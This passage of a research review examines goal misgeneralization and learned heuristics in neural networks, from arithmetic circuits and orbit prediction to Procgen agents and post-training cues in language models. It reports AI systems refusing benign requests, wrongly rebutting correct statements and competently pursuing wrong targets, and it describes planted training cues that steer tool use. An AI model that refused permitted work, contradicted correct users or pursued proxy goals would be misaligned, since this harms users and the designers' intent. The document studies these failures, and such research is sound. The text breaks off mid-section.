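Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a tidier account of nearly the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. Inside these models, a number $a$ corresponds to a position along a line together with positions on several circles,

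$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

The line and circles together make a kind of helix. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock face. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72. The position at 72 degrees is 2, the last digit of 12.

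The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. If a neuron read one position on the period-10 circle, we would expect it to respond to results ending in a particular digit, such as 8, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could model the inputs of individual neurons with their helices. The disagreement is about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a larger mechanism. The helix seems central to addition, since removing it impaired GPT-J's performance about as much as removing everything the model had stored about the number. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the helix captured less than a generic statistical summary of the same size.

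Later work suggests that the mechanism depends on how a model tokenizes numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When an answer took several tokens, the models had to solve remainder problems and developed circular representations. When it fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and which representation emerged depended on the optimizer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate circuits for separate digit positions. So training does not always produce a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

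The circuits seem to depend more on the task than on its wording. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. The models used similar circuits for sums written in numerals and in words, but different circuits for calculating an expression and for merely spelling it out.

Formats that share a circuit can still differ in accuracy. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of a set of multiplications right when they were written as Python code, 75.4% as plain symbols and 65.3% as word problems. The three formats shared a core of important neurons. When the model solved an addition or subtraction in one format but not in another, copying those neurons' activity from the successful run into the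 failed run corrected over 97% of the failures. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of the shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. The copied activity came from a run that had solved the same sum, so it may have just carried the answer over. Still, changing the format without changing the problem is a small distribution shift, and it can disrupt how strongly the right neurons respond. The resulting errors are a loss of competence, since there is no evidence that the model was pursuing a different answer.

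### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A collection of heuristics may look like knowledge of a general law until someone asks the model a new question about the same system. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called an inductive bias probe, which examines what a trained model learns from further training without looking inside it.

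The tester first specifies a world model, which assigns each input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The tester then makes many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and compares the copies' predictions on new inputs. Write $\hat{m}_D$ for the copy trained on dataset $D$. With two possible labels, the probe measures

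$$\begin{aligned}
R &= \Pr\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big],\\
S &= \Pr\big[\hat{m}_D(x) \ne \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big],
\end{aligned}$$

each rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A high $R$ means that the model treats inputs with the same state alike. A high $S$ means that it tells different states apart. Both are necessary, because a model that always gives the same answer has a perfect $R$.

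In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). The simulations used Newton's laws, so one might hope that the network had learned them.

They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They trained it further on thousands of other systems, then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five separate samples. The correct law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search returned five different formulas, all wrong.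 One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. For a simple comparison model that received the true masses and positions, the search returned the correct law every time.

The test is harsher than it first appears because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A network trained on positions alone would therefore gain little accuracy by representing that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two true force values from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula recovered from its predictions was still wrong, so missing information probably does not explain the whole failure.

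The Othello results are more mixed. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, yet it scored only 0.70 on $R$ and 0.62 on $S$. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which it didn't need to distinguish to predict legal moves. But training on Othello had clearly taught it something about the board. When both networks were trained to identify which player had more pieces, the trained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. A weak score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned only isolated heuristics.

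Vafa and colleagues say that their models behave *as if* they had task-specific heuristics, but they didn't trace any circuits, so they haven't shown that the heuristics exist inside the models. They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five solar systems, with 10 force values each and no hint that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. This was a small test of models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

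### Heuristics alongside deeper structure

There is good evidence that newer language models have learned more than surface rules, at least about language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, write that today's models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics". One of their examples is turning statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works for "The dog can swim", but it turns "The dog that has barked can swim" into the ungrammatical "Has the dog that barked can swim?" The correct rule depends on the sentence's structure and moves "can".

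In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks learned the word-order rule. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training sentences with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the structural rule, so the objective must have made the difference. Futrell and Mahowald also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of sentence structure changed its output, and others in which such representations carried over between languages. They concede that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalize as people do.

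Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact, general mechanisms coexist with crude heuristics inside a single model. In their view, we should ask which mechanism produces the answer to a given task, because it makes little sense to ask whether language models as a class understand things. This mix of mechanisms makes testing harder, because finding the right mechanism in a model doesn't show that the model will use it on the next input.

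### Can heuristics be dangerous without search?

The fact that a bag of heuristics can get sums wrong doesn't show that one could competently pursue a wrong target and do serious damage. Matthew Barnett argued that inner misalignment doesn't require internal search, and proposed an agent that runs a simple loop. It classifies its situation, looks up the actions for that situation, carries them out and starts again. Barnett called it a switch-case agent, after the programming statement that selects one of several branches.

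The example is a simulated lunar lander. Two flags mark the landing pad, but in training the pad is also always red. The agent learns three rules:

- If red ground is to the left, fire the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If red ground is to the right, fire the left at 50% and the right at 45%.
- If red ground is directly below, fire both at 35%.

In deployment the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, so the lander steers into the crater. It never compares plans and contains no explicit objective. It located the red ground correctly, so a mistake about the pad's location is only one way to describe the failure, and better information about the terrain wouldn't correct it.

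Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, accepted that simple cases like this exist. But he thought, without being sure, that an agent would need optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk.

Barnett answers that a branch can contain anything, including a subroutine that proves a theorem or finds the fastest route to Paris. Such a subroutine may well use search, but the error would still lie in the outer rule that decides when to call it and what input to give it. For example, a lander with an excellent route planner and the rule "plan a route to the red ground" reaches the crater more reliably than one with three thruster settings.

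Hubinger replied that this is just optimization with an objective chosen by a switch statement. Barnett thought this description added nothing, because one can invent an objective for any system, even a calculator. The choice of words matters in practice because a tool that looks for one explicit objective inside a network might find the harmless "reach these coordinates" and miss the rule that supplied the coordinates. Hubinger expected a fixed set of branches to be fairly easy to interpret, and worried more about agents whose branches depend on the results of their own searches.

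I think Hubinger is probably right that very capable agents will use search somewhere in their computation. But as Barnett points out, this doesn't mean the search causes the misalignment.

### When training should favour search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of how a task affects the choice between heuristics and search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. The model has four quantities:

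- $N$ is the number of kinds of situation in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- $P$ is the total number of bits that training supplies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model supplies itself, by searching, in whatever situation it faces.
- $f(x)$ is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a model capable of that much search.

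Training spends the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits on tuning heuristics and has to divide them among $N$ situations. The model's own search isn't divided, because the model only has to solve the situation in front of it. Each situation therefore receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the toy model assumes that training finds the $x$ that makes this total largest, subject to $f(x) \le P$.

Suppose $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so that doubling the amount of search requires four times as much training. (The paper doesn't specify $f$.) The best choice is then $x = N/2$, up to a maximum of 100, where search uses up the whole training budget.

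| Kinds of situation, $N$ | Best $x$ | Bits from tuned heuristics | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search is hardly worth learning when a model faces only two kinds of situation. If it faces a thousand, tuned heuristics alone would supply only 10 bits of optimization for each kind, while search supplies ten times as many. Learning more is worthwhile as long as training uses fewer than $N$ bits to add one more bit of search, where $N$ is the number of kinds of situation.

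However, gradient descent may not find the best $x$. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. If the first 2,500 bits used for search achieved nothing, search would only match heuristics alone at $N = 100$, and would do worse below that. The computation available to the model when it runs also limits $x$. In 2019 developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it, which was one reason Hubinger and colleagues expected most models of the time to use heuristics. Models that reason at length before answering have more computation available for search.

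The least realistic assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Arithmetic has tens of thousands of different sums, but one range neuron helps with thousands of them, so the effective $N$ is far smaller than the number of sums. The best chess and Go programs of 2019 used learned heuristics to guide a tree search that programmers had written by hand.

Hubinger and colleagues note that an environment can be varied at one level and uniform at another. The lander's training could include a thousand different terrains, each requiring its own route but all with a red pad. $N$ would then be 1,000 for routes, making search worthwhile, but only 1 for choosing where to land, so a fixed rule about red ground would be enough.

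## Trained agents that competently pursue the wrong target

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained real agents that failed in the same way as Barnett's hypothetical lunar lander, which steers into a red crater. They modified video games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. The agents had no memory and received only the pixels on the screen. Each trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which made it competent on levels it had never seen.

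### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the far right of every training level, next to a wall, then moved it to a random reachable place for the test. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

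Even an agent that ignores coins will bump into some of them, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

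Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more often in the test, and larger shares helped further. Training on 100,000 different levels had not helped, because the coin's position never varied. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

### Cheese, lines and gems

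Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to navigate mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They also trained a series of agents, each with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner than the last. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until it was quite large. This heuristic was harder to train away than the one in CoinRun. One possible reason is that an agent running right through a CoinRun level passes the coin wherever it is, so "run right and grab any coin nearby" always works, but "head for the upper right and take any cheese nearby" fails when the cheese is in the opposite corner, and none of the training mazes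 would have exposed this flaw.

A second version of the maze removed location as a cue. The agent trained to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines, but the training reward is equally consistent with pursuing yellow things.

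In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze and found that such agents' apparent preference for colour over shape can be explained by how they receive colour. An agent receives the red, green and blue values as separate images. Because a screen makes yellow by combining red and green, the agent can find a yellow line in either the red image or the green one.

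Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel detect both objects and choose the line, whereas agents relying on the red channel detect mainly the gem. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The apparent preference for colour therefore comes largely from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which can change from one training run to the next.

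Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single agent cannot tell from that agent alone whether it is typical.

### Keys and chests

Barnett also proposed the game behind the last of Langosco and colleagues' main experiments. The agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

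In the test, the agent took a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner.

Keys are only a means to the intended target, opening chests, but the agent came to treat them as a target. Langosco and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which gives it more regular signs of progress.

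### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions that must hold for goal misgeneralization to occur:

- The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that survive the shift.
- Some other reward $R'$ correlates with the intended reward $R$ in training, but correlates much less, or negatively, after the shift.

Agents trained without enough variety tend to memorize sequences of moves and lose their competence as soon as something changes. An agent that scored well in training would have no wrong target to pursue if there were no misleading $R'$.

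These conditions are not sufficient, because they only make it possible for an agent to learn the wrong target. As with the two parameter settings that fit the same training data, something else must determine which target the agent learns. In the 2% experiment, the levels were as varied as before and running to the end still led to the coin in at least 98% of them, so both conditions held, but most of the misgeneralization disappeared.

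Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases. They expect training to favour a proxy over the real objective when the proxy uses simpler features or the agent achieves it more often. Almost every realistic task is varied and full of proxies, so a developer can't use those two conditions to identify which tasks are dangerous.

### An agent that changes its own environment

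In all these experiments, the researchers created the shift. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that created its own. It lives on a small grid with up to ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. If $n$ trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

$$\max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

The chance of a new tree growing is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none, so the best policy is to chop more slowly when trees are scarce.

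The agent learned continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so clumsy that the grid was usually full of trees, and any improvement in its chopping brought more reward. Once it became good enough to clear the grid, its reward fell to almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers lowered the minimum chance of regrowth from one in a million to zero, the trees never came back.

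While trees were plentiful, the goals "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required the agent to get better at chopping. Once it chopped well enough to make trees scarce, the two goals required different behavior.

This shift is more natural than a moved coin, but it is less clearly a case of a wrong target. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended task at the time, and an agent that took so long to learn restraint may not yet have been able to manage a forest.

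### Predicting targets from an agent's training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history shapes its later targets. They trained 298 agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with another object. In total, 190 agents trained with distractors that didn't affect the reward, and the other 108 trained without them.

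Brown and Young put two objects in a maze, ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either. The 24 objects made 276 pairs. Many of these tests have no right answer, since an agent trained only on red crosses has had no feedback on whether a blue cross is better than a red diamond. The study therefore measures how targets generalize to new situations, whether or not they generalize wrongly.

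The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, and $B$ one more than $C$, the agent should choose $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time and over $C$ 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs identified the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had given the agents no reason to rank unfamiliar objects so coherently. The 89.7% doesn't measure how well training history predicts an agent's choices, because the scores came from the same agent's other choices.

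Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, although one trained on a red diamond mostly chose red objects. Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds.

When the two targets shared a feature, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new target. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which one learned feature slows the learning of others.

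The finding about shape seems to contradict the yellow gem result, but a difference in cell size may partly explain this. Brown and Young's cells were 16 pixels wide, while Langosco and colleagues' maze fit 25 cells across 64 pixels, so each was less than three pixels wide and its shape would have been much harder to detect. Cell size can't explain everything, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek used larger cells and colour still mattered.

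### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young use a method called latent policy gradients to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates training on those. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. At each step, the simulation adjusts the ten numbers to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. An extra term in the objective stops this probability from reaching 1.

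When there is no distractor and the simulation runs until it settles, training on a goal $g$ changes the value $v(x)$ of every object $x$ by a simple rule:

$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = v(x) + \big(V - v(g)\big)\,\frac{K(x,g)}{K(g,g)}.$$

Here $V$ is the value at which training stops, and $K$ measures how similarly the network treats two objects. The more an object resembles the goal, the more value it gains. If the goal is already valuable when a stage begins, the agent has little left to learn. The full method has 57 constants, and Brown and Young fitted a single set of them for all the agents.

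The published constants are enough to work through the red diamond example. The calculation assumes all values start at zero, which is slightly simpler than the fitted model. The table shows how much colour and shape contribute to the final value of a red cross.

| Training | From red | From cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 75% | 25% |

After the first stage of the two-stage pipeline, the colour red already gives a red cross 42% of the value it needs. The second stage adds only the remaining 58%, part of which also goes to red. The agent therefore reaches red crosses mainly because of their colour, though it would have relied on shape if it had started the second stage untrained.

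When fitted to all the data, the method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. That fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young removed the "neither object" outcome from the comparison. They also measured the gap between predicted and observed choice frequencies, which was 0.151 for the method and 0.368 for random guessing. The smallest gap possible for any model that gives each object a fixed value was 0.092. On pipelines left out of the fitting, the method's gap rose only slightly, to 0.153. When the constants came only from single-stage agents, the method still predicted two-stage agents much better than chance, with a gap of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for random guessing.

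A version that considered only the last stage did much worse, at 0.204 on the full data. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so the order added little overall, although it had a clear effect on pipelines with a shared feature.

All of these results come from one small network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. Brown and Young used a single random seed for each agent. They argue that the many similar pipelines partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest repeated runs could still differ considerably.

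### Are the shifts too artificial?

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) called the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. All the examples in the review came from demonstrations, not deployed systems, and some used crude shifts, such as moving cheese that had always been in one corner during training. Hadshar found no case of real-world harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these examples are little evidence of how common the failure is.

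Some of the shifts are less contrived. The tree-chopping agent caused its own shift, and in another of Shah and colleagues' games the only change was a longer episode. In that game, the agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced time without monsters and behaved sensibly.

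These examples answer the complaint about crude shifts, but they are still toy games. The 2% result in CoinRun partly supports the critics, since ordinary training data may well contain a few exceptions to any given heuristic. But Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the coin's position, and a developer may not know what to vary. However, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training methods based on regret, the gap between an agent's reward and the best achievable, are more robust.

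### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

Hadshar also objects that behaviour can't show which goal an agent has learned, or whether it has learned one. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote Shah and colleagues' paper, conceded this in an interview that Hadshar quotes: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the end of a level might be aiming for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

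The agents learn with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there, and peaked just before the wall. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Neither had learned to value the coin, and no single goal describes the whole agent.

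Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $h$, one in which the agent pursues some reward $R$ and one in which it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule $d$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(h) = \sum_R p(h \mid R)\,q(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(h) = \sum_d p(h \mid d)\,q(d).$$

The weights $q$ express how plausible each reward or rule is in advance. If the agent earns little reward after the shift but $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a simple grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to paths that led to the goal's old position, and about 7% to paths that were random until they reached a memorized route.

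This support is weaker than it seems because the researchers scripted the paths instead of taking them from trained networks, and the devices could respond only to the square directly in front of them. Beating such limited rules doesn't exclude a richer heuristic such as "go to the upper right". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

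Hadshar suggests in reply that a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is functionally misaligned, whatever is inside it. This fits the broad meaning of inner misalignment but is less helpful for predicting the next failure, because a rule to move right and a plan to reach the wall produce the same behaviour until someone opens the wall. Brown and Young's scores are slightly more informative because they predict choices they were not fitted to, but a stable collection of heuristics could also produce consistent choices.

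### Looking inside the maze agent

A better reply is to examine the network's internals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at some point.

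The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so "reach the corner" is a poor description of its goal. It was more likely to reach nearby cheese. Even when the path to the cheese was equally long, the straight-line distance helped predict the agent's choice. This fits the rule "head for the upper right and take any cheese nearby".

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. To check that the 11 channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.

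They could also manually raise just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, which often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze. This gave only partial control, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

These results show that the agent has an internal representation of a target that helps to steer it, which behaviour alone could not establish. But the 11 channels represent the cheese, the target the designers intended. The evidence about the corner is weaker. Mini and colleagues compared the network's activity in a maze with its activity when the reachable top right point was higher up. Adding the difference made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. They did not trace a circuit for seeking the corner, and their results do not show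 that the agent searches through possible routes.

### Limited networks or easier rules

Each of these failures is better explained by the agent learning an easier rule than by its network being unable to represent the right one. In CoinRun, agents with the same architecture collected the coin once its position varied in training. The shield-collecting agents needed only longer episodes, and the tree-chopping agent eventually learned to limit its chopping with the same network. The maze agent even tracked the cheese that it sometimes ignored.

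The yellow gem experiment is a partial exception. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the original game's image to 64×64 pixels made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Training cannot teach an agent to walk reliably to an object missing from its input. But when they redesigned the maze so that both objects were always visible, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the failure can occur without missing pixels.

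The keys-and-chests case is harder to classify. Valuing every key is an easy rule that worked well in training, but an agent that chases the pictures of keys in its inventory may also be failing to distinguish them from keys in the maze. Training the same network on mazes with plenty of keys would help settle this, but Langosco and colleagues do not report that experiment.

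## Misleading cues learned by large language models

Language models also learn rules that hold only in their training data, and the misleading feature can be as small as a turn of phrase. Developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations and rewards. Post-training uses many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting false claims. If the prompts in one dataset happen to share similar wording, that wording predicts the behaviour as well as the intended reason does, much as the end of the level predicted the coin in CoinRun.

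*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found signs that commercial models had learned misleading cues. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently add, but something in the question triggered a rebuttal.

### A search for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built SURF, a search tool that needs only the ability to send a model prompts. The user describes a failure in words, such as contradicting someone who is right. SURF also needs a stock of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions like "the query is in Russian". A language model extracted these from an open training dataset. Each round of the search has four steps:

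- A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes.
- The model under test answers them.
- Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
- SURF saves the highest-scoring prompts so far and draws their attributes more often in the next round.

If saved prompt $j$ has score $s_j$ and attributes $A_j$, the weight of attribute $a$ is

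$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j].$$

An attribute that appears in two saved prompts with scores of 90 and 70 has a weight of 160. The next round therefore draws it twice as often as an attribute that appears in only one prompt with a score of 80.

The table gives the percentage of SURF's 75 final outputs that showed each failure.

| Model | Unneeded code | Wrong rebuttal | Refusal of a benign request |
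|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 85 | 97 |

Ordinary users would see far lower failure rates, because SURF selects prompts that make models fail. But the failures didn't depend on the prompts' exact wording. The researchers reworded each of the top prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version, and the average failure rate was still generally in the tens of percent. Most tests ran the models without a system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before a conversation. With Anthropic's published system prompts added, the Claude models failed much less often, but they still sometimes failed.

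Even when a failure is reliable, its cue can be hard to identify. Haiku wrongly answered "no" in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is 2+5=7 true?", but in none of the trials of "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues tried about 60 versions of the question and saw no clear pattern. Without Anthropic's training data, they couldn't check whether a particular dataset had caused the error.

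### Following a failure back to 250 questions

They could check this for Tülu 3, because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI released all of its training data. Their second tool, TURF, works backward from a bad answer. A language model first describes every training prompt and every training response with ten attributes each, and TURF groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. Given a bad answer, the procedure is then:

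1. Select the attributes of the answer that are most responsible for the failure.
2. Retrieve the 1,000 most similar response attributes from the training data.
3. Count how often each cluster of prompt attributes accompanies them.
4. Report the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count as the likely trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded prompts that hadn't asked for any. TURF reported elaborate vocabulary as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

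A high count shows only a correlation, and TURF doesn't adjust for how common an attribute is in the data overall. For another failure, Murray and colleagues tested the cause directly by retraining models on altered data. One of Tülu 3's datasets contains about 11,000 prompts that teach it to challenge false premises. About 250 of them credit a person with something they didn't invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the sample responses correct the mistake. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

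In those 250 questions, the false premise is the core feature, and the form "When did X invent Y?" is a shortcut feature. A model can fit them all by denying the premise of any question in that form. Retrained models denied fewer true inventions when the researchers removed some of these questions, or when they added questions of the same form about true inventions, with ordinary answers. In every case the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so they didn't need the shortcut to do the intended task. Leaving out the whole dataset of 11,000 prompts also reduced false denials, which suggests a general habit of pushing back contributed.

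The behaviour changed with how often the question's form and the false premise occurred together, which is strong evidence for a learned heuristic. The failure is also an inner misalignment, because nobody would have written a sample answer that denied Franklin's invention.

Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a typesetting language, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the responses use sympy, a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. Adding LaTeX formatting to ordinary problems made the model use sympy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it invented the library's output. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Larger models also have such habits. Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion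 parameters, and all of them had learned three other cues.

### Planting a cue for a tool

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted their own cues, so they knew which ones the model could have learned. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python, which helps with the mathematics. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In one run, they began every factual question, but no mathematics problem, with a fake source tag containing "WEB_INDEX_742".

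In the test, the agent received each new mathematics problem twice, once with the tag and once without. If $\pi$ is the rate at which the agent calls tool $T$, the effect of cue $a$ on problem $x$ is

$$\Delta = \pi(T \mid x, a) - \pi(T \mid x).$$

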